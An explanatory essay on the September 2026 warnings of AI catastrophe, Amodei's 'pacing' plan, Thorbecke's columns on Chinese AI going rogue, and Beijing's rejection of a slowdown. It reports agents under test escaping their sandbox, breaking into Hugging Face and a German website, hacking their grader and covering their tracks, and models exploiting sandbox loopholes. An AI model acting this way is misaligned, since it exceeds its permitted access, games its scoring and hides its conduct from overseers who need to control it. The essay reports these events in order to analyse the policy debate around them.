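# China and the sceptical responses to the September 2026 AI apocalypse warnings

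## The September 2026 warnings and the terms of the debate

In the second week of September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, publicly warned that AI could kill every human being, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. The warnings soon reached the governments of the United States and China, which both rejected a slowdown but agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Much of the debate since then has been about whether Chinese companies would also slow down, and whether their systems are advanced enough for the danger to arise in China at all.

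The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic builds the Claude family of frontier models, and its chief rival, OpenAI, makes ChatGPT. The fear common to the warnings is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, the work of getting a model to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. People inside and outside the industry had voiced this fear for years, and by September 2026 they could also point to specific incidents.

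### The break-ins of July

The incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Developers test how well their agents can hack by giving them hacking exercises inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that the agent should not be able to leave.

In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Hugging Face is best known as a place to find open-weight models. The developers of such a model publish its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. (Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and Amodei's proposals on China depend partly on their staying secret.)

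*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) briefly describes the incident that alarmed people. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he linked his description to an investigation published in late August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader", the part of the test that scored its performance, which suggests that the agents were pursuing the score more than the task. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) adds that the agents covered their tracks. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a swarm with the same disposition and greater abilities.

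Anthropic made a similar announcement within about a week of OpenAI's, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher resigns with warning* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring. More cases came out in early September. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed another case of a model hacking outside systems, and that Reuters reported a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials had kept quiet about the hijacking.

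### The July letter and recursive self-improvement

At the end of July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and by mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed. Their central request, quoted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), was for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" rather than for a halt. Singer, who like Leicht writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, takes this to mean verification tools, which would let a company show its rivals and governments that it is keeping a promise to go slower. Such tools hardly exist yet, and Singer notes that nobody is sure what is technically possible.

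The word "automated" in that sentence refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This matters to the debate because, if each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them, write rules for them or even understand them. Leicht reports that researchers at the AI companies increasingly find that their models help them develop better models, faster and faster, and that some of these researchers see this as the start of recursive self-improvement.

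OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed under tighter controls, as Agence France-Presse reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it told reporters was significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest released model.

In early September, several OpenAI executives suggested that the leading companies should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to build confidence in their safety measures. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post and wanted governments worldwide to make international coordination on AI development a top priority. The post was fairly striking given his role, but it drew attention mostly from people who follow the industry, while the resignation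 that came next reached a far larger audience.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He did this work first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more careful company. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

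Coxon made two separate claims, which later critics have not always kept apart. He wrote first that the people who build AI earnestly think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. His second claim was about the companies' conduct. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) sets out his complaint against each employer. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it well but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. Coxon regarded Anthropic's efforts as sincere, but concluded that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans unless governments step in or the developers slow down together.

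He explained only in general terms in his posts how the harm would come about. He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources", and he wrote that progress towards each was already visible and not slowing.

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed with the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI whose abilities exceed those of humans) and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from current models low.

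Samuel Marks, the head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted in support, making clear that he was speaking for himself and not the company. In his experience, more senior employees are more worried. He said companies build the technology anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and he described the available alignment techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also pointed to the summer's break-ins.

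Estimates like Hubinger's are personal judgements of a probability that nobody has a way to measure. His was not unusual, though. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

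The warnings came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October and at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. In February it had removed a pledge from its safety charter to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that a pause by one company would let less cautious ones lead the industry. No US federal law regulated AI models, so a company that wanted to stop had no assurance that the others would.

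### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday, four days after Coxon's posts. Puel reads it as a change of doctrine. In January Amodei had already written that AI posed an existential risk, but he thought slowing it down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Now he argued for what he called pacing, which meant deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time over each one to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

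He cited two recent developments as his reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, which he wrote was mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He saw recursive self-improvement starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thought that if unchecked it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

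A slowdown is only worthwhile if researchers can use the extra time, and Amodei conceded that doubts about this were once justified. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, models could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone very effectively, and studying them for alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that if pacing gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), contains the underlying assumption that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks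 wrong.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei did not think had to happen strictly in order.

The first step is to embed independent evaluators, from METR for example, in every frontier company, with permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what other companies did, and he asked governments to require it of the rest. The other two steps depend on it, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check whether the company is keeping it.

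In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, so Amodei expected to need targeted exemptions from American antitrust rules. He did not specify exactly what the companies would limit. Leicht's candidates include capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and the way a company divides its resources between running its current models and developing new ones.

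In the third, global step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states, but only "to the extent this is possible", and they would have to account for how hard it is to verify that those states comply.

Within hours, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that they agreed. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts the head of Google DeepMind as a third supporter by Saturday night. Altman was most definite about the first step, promising that OpenAI too would bring in independent evaluators. A few days later, Leicht observed that the rest of the industry had not yet engaged much with the plan's substance, and that part of the industry did not support it.

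### The essay's passages on China

In the plan's second step, China limits how much the democracies can slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing among them "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", by which he chiefly meant the Chinese Communist Party. For example, if American models were eight months ahead, the American companies could together slow down by up to eight months. If they slowed down by more than that and Chinese projects did not slow down too, the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

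Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He went further in the week of the resignation. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quoted him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter".

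*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in full Amodei's argument that the world would be worse off if China overtook the United States in AI. He says projects associated with the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", so a Chinese lead might end in loss of control. Even if it did not, he argues, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

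The practical proposals follow from this, and most of them are about keeping the lead or widening it:

- On chips, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The United States already had export controls, rules that restrict such sales. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, since a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one remotely.
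- On distillation, he called for action against companies in authoritarian countries that do it without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. It requires no break-in, only a great many answers from the stronger model.
- On security, he wanted AI companies to protect themselves better against the theft of model weights. A thief who has the weights has the model itself and does not need to imitate it.

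Amodei presented these measures as ways to stop China from narrowing the gap. They also affect pacing, because the size of the lead determines how much time American companies can spend on safety. Someone who accepts the premise can therefore favour both tighter controls and a slowdown, as Amodei did.

He was much less specific about bringing China under similar limits. He left that to the third step, which he assigned to governments and made conditional on coordination being possible and each side being able to verify what the other is doing. In an interview with CBS News the next day, he said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to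 China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, notes that in the same interview Amodei described his position on China as hawkish and was ready to call only one agreement achievable, a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

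## Catherine Thorbecke's column on Chinese AI going rogue

Amodei wrote about China mainly as a competitor that might refuse to slow down. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke took up a possibility he had mentioned only briefly, that the system to escape human control might be Chinese.

Thorbecke writes about Asian technology from Tokyo. *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech* (Roush, 2024) reports that she joined Bloomberg from CNN Business in June 2024 and had earlier spent more than six years at ABC News. Newsday, on Long Island, reprinted her column on 1 October as *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The Korea Times followed on 6 October, and The Korea Herald on 7 October under the title "What if Chinese AI goes rogue?".

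Thorbecke objects to reverence for the machines and to fatalism about the race to build them, but she accepts that they may be dangerous. Her opening, read alone, could suggest that she thinks the warnings are nonsense. She writes that she has "tried to reject" a cultlike deference to all-powerful computers, and with it the idea that if Silicon Valley does not build them, someone else, probably China, will. From her second paragraph, which begins with "Yet", she explains why she finds the danger hard to dismiss. She mentions the summer's incidents, the growing number of company researchers who speak of existential danger, and the concerns of this kind that Anthropic had raised with investors in the prospectus for its share sale.

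Thorbecke had taken such risks seriously before. In a September 2024 column, reprinted in Taipei Times (2024), she discussed a warning about loss of control from a group of eminent scientists. She wrote that many people said the scientists were wrong, but that the risks seemed too high to write off entirely.

The Korea Times made the opposite error in its summary above the column, describing Thorbecke as arguing that the two countries should slow the race. She wrote only that accelerating it is the wrong answer, and two weeks earlier she had mocked the best-known proposal for slowing it.

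### The argument and its premises

Thorbecke starts from the Hugging Face break-in, which she treats as evidence that agents misbehave. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) in China, and the Chinese industry has been putting significantly more resources into agents. Even people with no technical background are willing to try them, and her example is OpenClaw, an agent that became a craze in China in the spring of 2026. She concludes that if agents are inherently riskier, it is "likely only a matter of time" before Chinese tools behave in worrying ways. She repeats the prediction at the end, if Chinese systems really are just months behind and the country's push for agents succeeds.

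Thorbecke argues that neither the United States nor China should accelerate AI development, referring to a Huawei chairman's suggestion that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks. She wants companies and researchers in the two countries to exchange information about risks directly, because she doubts that regulators can keep up with the technical knowledge or that a government hotline would prevent anything. She also thinks lawmakers in Washington should stop citing China as their reason for doing nothing.

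The premise about agents is well supported. China is ahead in deploying them at home, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire you for using it, while many Chinese ones might fire you for not using it. The Chinese state is also pushing adoption through its AI Plus initiative, which requires 70 per cent AI penetration in key industries by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*.

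Thorbecke's own earlier work shows why OpenClaw is a weaker example than she makes it in October. In an April column carried by Taipei Times (2026), she wrote that the queues at installation events showed how much help ordinary people needed with a tool made for technical users. She expected the consumer craze to fade. Some people who had charged to install OpenClaw were already charging to remove it or to recover files it had deleted. She thought business use would last, along with the training data that millions of experiments would give Chinese developers. She also noted that officials were telling employees of state-backed agencies not to use OpenClaw while local governments competed to subsidise companies that deployed agents.

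The October column's conclusion depends on agents being inherently riskier, which it states only as an "if". The April column gives a reason to believe this. As an agent becomes more useful, it needs more access and can do more damage. An agent with free access to someone's computer can delete or leak files, which a chatbot without that access cannot do. The argument is persuasive about how much damage is possible, but it does not show that agents will pursue things nobody asked them to do, as OpenAI's did in July. Only evidence about how actual models behave could show that.

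How bold the prediction is therefore depends on what counts as worrying behaviour. If deleted files count, Chinese users had seen it by April. If Thorbecke means agents that break out and attack another company, she names no Chinese case outside a test. She does cite a paper, co-authored by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that calls agent behaviour "untrustworthy", and a report that Kimi K3, a model from DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox. The Kimi K3 report probably supports her conclusion more than all the general premises do, because it describes something a particular Chinese model did.

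The count of nearly 1,000 models is much weaker evidence. It gives a frontier model the same weight as a small one built for a bank's call centre, and only the first could plausibly do what OpenAI's agents did. A shortage of chips also limits who can train at the frontier. Practitioners in China described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and frontier training still relies largely on foreign hardware that Chinese companies reach through partners abroad. In September Thorbecke had cited a study of 10 leading Chinese developers, which is closer to the relevant number. She uses the larger figure mainly to show how fierce the competition is, and it supports that point reasonably well, since a crowded market gives every company a reason to release early.

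She gives no source for Chinese systems being "just months behind", and this claim too is conditional. If the gap is eight months, the figure Amodei used as an illustration, and incidents depend on capability alone, Chinese agents would reach the level of July's break-ins around March 2027. The second assumption is doubtful, because a developer's training methods and precautions also matter. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), describes the Chinese companies as fast followers. He says they see the Americans as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can piggyback on that work. If they are right, Chinese models may be safer than American ones were at the same level of capability, but if the American methods turn out not to work, they won't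 work for Chinese developers either.

Thorbecke does not mention that many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which would have helped her case. A developer can pause its own tests after an incident, but it cannot pause a model that other people are running on their own machines. Chinese labs may not keep releasing open-weight models, however. Asia Society found that Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, but there were also public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

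Her remaining premise is that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. She takes this from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, and the argument appears to come from Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In the passages that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists mostly expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) to need interaction with the physical world, through robots for instance, whereas Silicon Valley imagines a rapid explosion entirely in software. This supports Thorbecke's point that each side sees little of what the other is building. It gives less support to the fear of a sudden Chinese runaway, because a process that has to wait for robots to try things in the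 real world would presumably be slower.

Other evidence suggests that the difference is narrowing. In September, CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covered "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies. Two months later, jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". These are plans and ambitions, which don't show how much progress anyone has made.

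### Does China make the race inevitable?

Thompson, an American journalist, describes a more careful version of the fatalism that Thorbecke rejects in her first sentence. He often hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't do so unless China does too. Since China won't slow down, they conclude, America can't either. Thompson adds that the people who defend American strategy to him in this way often begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

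Thorbecke has been arguing against versions of this argument for two years. Her oldest reply is that China regulates AI too. In 2024, when opponents of a Californian safety bill warned that it would let "places like China take the lead", she answered that China was advancing rapidly despite heavy-handed oversight and American export controls. In October 2026 she argued that because China has burdensome regulations, using it as the bogeyman is no longer convincing.

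This is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation would hand China the lead, but a poor one to the four-step argument, because of what the Chinese rules cover. The ones she described in Taipei Times require labels on deepfakes, make developers tell the government how their algorithms are trained, and impose safety tests that partly check whether a model's answers fit socialist values. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* says the primary purpose of such measures is to maintain the Party's political control. A company could comply with all of them and still build an agent that escapes from its sandbox. China's experience with these rules also provides little evidence of what a country would lose by limiting capabilities, which is what a slowdown would involve.

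In her column of 10 September, Thorbecke wrote that China's earlier regulation emphasised political controls, and that concern there had since shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. A new Chinese policy document, which she cites in October, does mention loss of control. But the sentence about burdensome regulations doesn't distinguish the political controls from these newer concerns, and a reader could easily conclude that China already restricts the dangers Coxon and Hubinger were worried about.

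Her second reply is better. She wrote in September that American companies say China leaves them no choice, yet the fiercest pressure on them since the launch of ChatGPT seems to have come from one another. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its safety pledge, that less cautious companies would get ahead, partly supports her. If most of the pressure comes from inside the United States, American companies could relieve much of it by agreeing among themselves. Such an agreement is the second step of Amodei's plan, so Thorbecke is closer to him on this point than her tone suggests.

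She also appeals to Beijing's self-interest, arguing that a party so concerned with keeping order has little reason to let autonomous machines run wild. She expects this to make some cooperation possible. The argument is aimed at the third step, that China won't slow down, but it doesn't show that China would, because a government can want to keep AI under control and still develop it as fast as possible. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could come to threaten human survival, but according to jacquesthibs it did not call for slowing down. Similarly, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

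Thorbecke's premise that Chinese systems are only months behind supports her point that Chinese accidents may be close, but it also helps the other side. By Amodei's reckoning, a small lead leaves American companies very little time to slow down on their own. Thorbecke can accept both points because she never asks for a one-sided slowdown, but she can't use the short gap as evidence that competition with China is imaginary.

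Thorbecke could also have asked what the winner of the race would gain. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. (In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.) But he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", and says that people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. Bauschard, who presses Amodei on the same point, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would no longer matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant.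 If the prize is smaller than Bessent and Amodei believe, falling behind for a few months matters less, and the second step of the argument is much weaker.

Thorbecke's column seems to have drawn no published reply. Other writers made similar arguments that autumn, some much more harshly. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece, accused the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to sell the building of AI infrastructure to a critical public. In November, Liu and Widder (2026) asked how real the race is in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. They compared the alarm over DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the reaction to Sputnik in 1957, when Americans took a satellite the size of a beach ball as proof that their country was falling behind. Neither piece expresses Thorbecke's worry that the Chinese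 systems could themselves go wrong.

### Her columns from September to December

The October column was Thorbecke's third of four on the subject in under three months. The first, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), ran on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. The two governments had just said they would resume AI safety talks after a two-year halt. Thorbecke thought that trusting Beijing was unrealistic and that nobody should attempt a package deal. She thought each side only needed to know enough about what the other feared, and what it was doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. She wanted the talks kept separate from the trade dispute so that nobody could exchange tariffs or chips for safety promises. She also wanted many more informal meetings of experts, and of officials attending in a private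 capacity. Chinese and Western groups had held about a dozen of these since 2023.

This would achieve little in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever it learns about the other. Visibility helps if each government would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. Thorbecke evidently has this second situation in mind, and quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing will "assume the worst". That view is plausible for loss of control, since the winner of the race would suffer along with the loser, but it is much less clear whether either government sees it that way.

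*AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) appeared on 15 September, after Amodei had published his plan. Thorbecke called "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase" and wrote that few of its backers seemed to know what it meant. She argued that a vague call to slow down was a feeble response if they really feared that self-improving AI would end humanity. She wanted policymakers to demand "maximum transparency" about the risks companies were seeing now, instead of disclosures that arrive months after an incident.

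The criticism is partly right, because Amodei's second step was vague about what companies would limit. But his first step, the embedded evaluators, is a fairly concrete transparency measure. Thorbecke credits him for writing that the public deserves to know what is going on, so she objects to the slogan and the slowdown more than to the whole plan.

As a model for sharing risks across borders, Thorbecke cited a recent case in which Californian security researchers told Tencent, the owner of the Chinese app WeChat, about a serious flaw, and Tencent quickly fixed it. The comparison is limited because Tencent had good reason to want to know about a flaw in its own product, while a company whose model has misbehaved has reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the hijacked German website. An honest account of how an agent broke out may also reveal to competitors what the agent can do. These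 reasons for silence support making disclosure compulsory, as Thorbecke asks policymakers at home to do, but no authority could compel it between the United States and China.

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), published on 1 December, is the most hopeful of the four about Chinese companies. In September she had told them to improve their basic safety practices, citing the research group Concordia AI's finding that only five of 10 leading developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. Now she thought they were getting more serious. Her baseline was an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Against this she set several steps from recent weeks:

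- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, for its Hy4 model. It included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu conducted security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
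- Alibaba announced new guardrails for its flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Of these steps, only DeepSeek's assessment is explicitly about loss of control, though Tencent's evaluations may cover it. Moonshot's change addresses a different problem by making its model less useful to human attackers, although an agent that is worse at hacking would also find it harder to break out of a sandbox. Alibaba could have commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself. Still, Amodei had asked American companies for roughly this kind of outside evaluation in September, and two of the largest Chinese developers had now paid for some version of it or published the results. Thorbecke doubted that the trend would be enough.

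Her hopes for governments had shrunk since September, when she saw a narrow opening in the official talks. After the November summit she wrote that "even a skeptic like me had hoped for more". In context, she is sceptical about what Washington and Beijing can agree on, not about the danger, since the same column describes rogue AI as a problem for both countries. She now looked mostly to companies and researchers for progress, though she had been recommending informal exchanges between them since September. She still hated the phrase "pacing the frontier" and still expected self-interest to achieve more than any accord.

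She also returned to what she calls America's favourite "but-China" argument. A safety laboratory in Shanghai had tested five open-weight models for early signs of loss of control, and she wrote that work of this kind was "punching holes" in the claim that America can't slow down because of China. Such testing does weaken the idea that China takes no interest in safety. But Chinese companies can test their models carefully and still develop them at full speed, and none of the five on her list had offered to slow down.

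## The Chinese government's rejection of the slowdown call

The Chinese government responded to Amodei on Monday 14 September, two days after he published his essay. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a regular press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He added that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

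### The official statements and the Global Times

Guo speaks for the government, so his few sentences are the most authoritative Chinese response. A Fortune article, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), interpreted them as a rejection of the slowdown. That is a fair reading, since the government could have welcomed the idea if it liked it. But Guo criticised how people were talking about AI and did not say how fast China meant to develop it.

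"Fear-mongering" is also harsher than the Chinese wording. In *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), a Chinese report by the state news agency Xinhua, Guo says that spreading various "threat narratives" serves nobody's interest. He was answering a question that mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger the United States, so he may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat at least as much as to talk of human extinction.

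A third official remark has been misreported as a response to Amodei's essay. On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof of this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American announcements that Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale. Stan's source, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), gives the order of events correctly. It quotes the ministry because Amodei had also called for a crackdown on distillation, which is probably how the mistake arose. On 18 September, the Global Times quoted a university researcher, Liang Huaixin, who made much the same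 accusation in response to the essay itself.

The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a Global Times editorial of 13 September. The Global Times is a tabloid under the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and is often more combative than the ministries. Its editorials show what the authorities are happy to see in print but do not commit the government to a policy. The Global Times said the essay looked like a reasonable statement about safety but was really a plan to contain China. The Straits Times quoted the editorial as saying that the essay's true aim was to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance.

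The full Chinese text of the editorial, in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), concedes that the rapid progress of AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control of the technology, and that all of humanity faces this problem. The Reuters and Associated Press reports left this concession out. The editorial disputes Amodei's remedy and motives but accepts the danger, at least in general terms.

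The paper then published two longer articles, in which Chinese experts made most of the arguments. The first, on 14 September, reported that Amodei's essay mentioned China 12 times. The second, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), came out on 18 September and presented itself as an investigation into why American executives had changed their position.

Chinese state media had distrusted Anthropic for months by then. In May the company published a policy paper on competition with China, and Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had advised Washington to get tougher instead of calling for dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published a long article about Anthropic on 30 August, nine days before Coxon resigned. The September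 articles presented Amodei's essay as part of a story their readers already knew.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

The Global Times's main charge is that the slowdown call serves Anthropic's business. Its 18 September article points out that the essay appeared the day after news broke of the company's plans for a share sale, which Reuters reported could raise $100 billion. It also lists what Anthropic had recently agreed to spend on computing power:

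- $35 billion with Lambda
- $45 billion with Nscale
- about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX
- more than $100 billion with Amazon Web Services over 10 years

Excluding SpaceX, these contracts total at least $180 billion. The article also cites The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work while Amodei urged the industry to do so. OpenAI, which endorsed the call, had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

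Two of the paper's experts explain how the warnings might help Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, says that talk of AI deciding the future of civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, says the slowdown could let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. Either could be true, but together they make the theory very hard to test, because the warnings would appear to serve the company whether it did well or badly.

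The timing is weak evidence that the warning was marketing. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Coxon's resignation that week gave him another reason to publish when he did. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear. He was describing people who play down their fears in public, which is the opposite of a marketing campaign. Outsiders can't check what he heard, but he had left the industry and no longer had a job in it to protect.

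The computing contracts are better evidence, though they support only part of the charge. They show that Anthropic expects to keep growing, but not that it would profit from a slowdown, because a company that has promised to pay for that much computing power needs revenue from new models more than most companies do. The contracts are also consistent with Amodei's plan, under which companies would continue to train models and serve customers, although they would count against him much more if he had called for a halt.

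The charge of not slowing down was fair to Anthropic in September, but less fair to OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

When Anthropic dropped its safety pledge in February, it gave its reason for not stopping alone. An earlier report on a possible pause, which Fudan University summarised, follows the same reasoning. The pause it describes would apply only if frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. The position is coherent but also very convenient, since it lets every company wait for the others.

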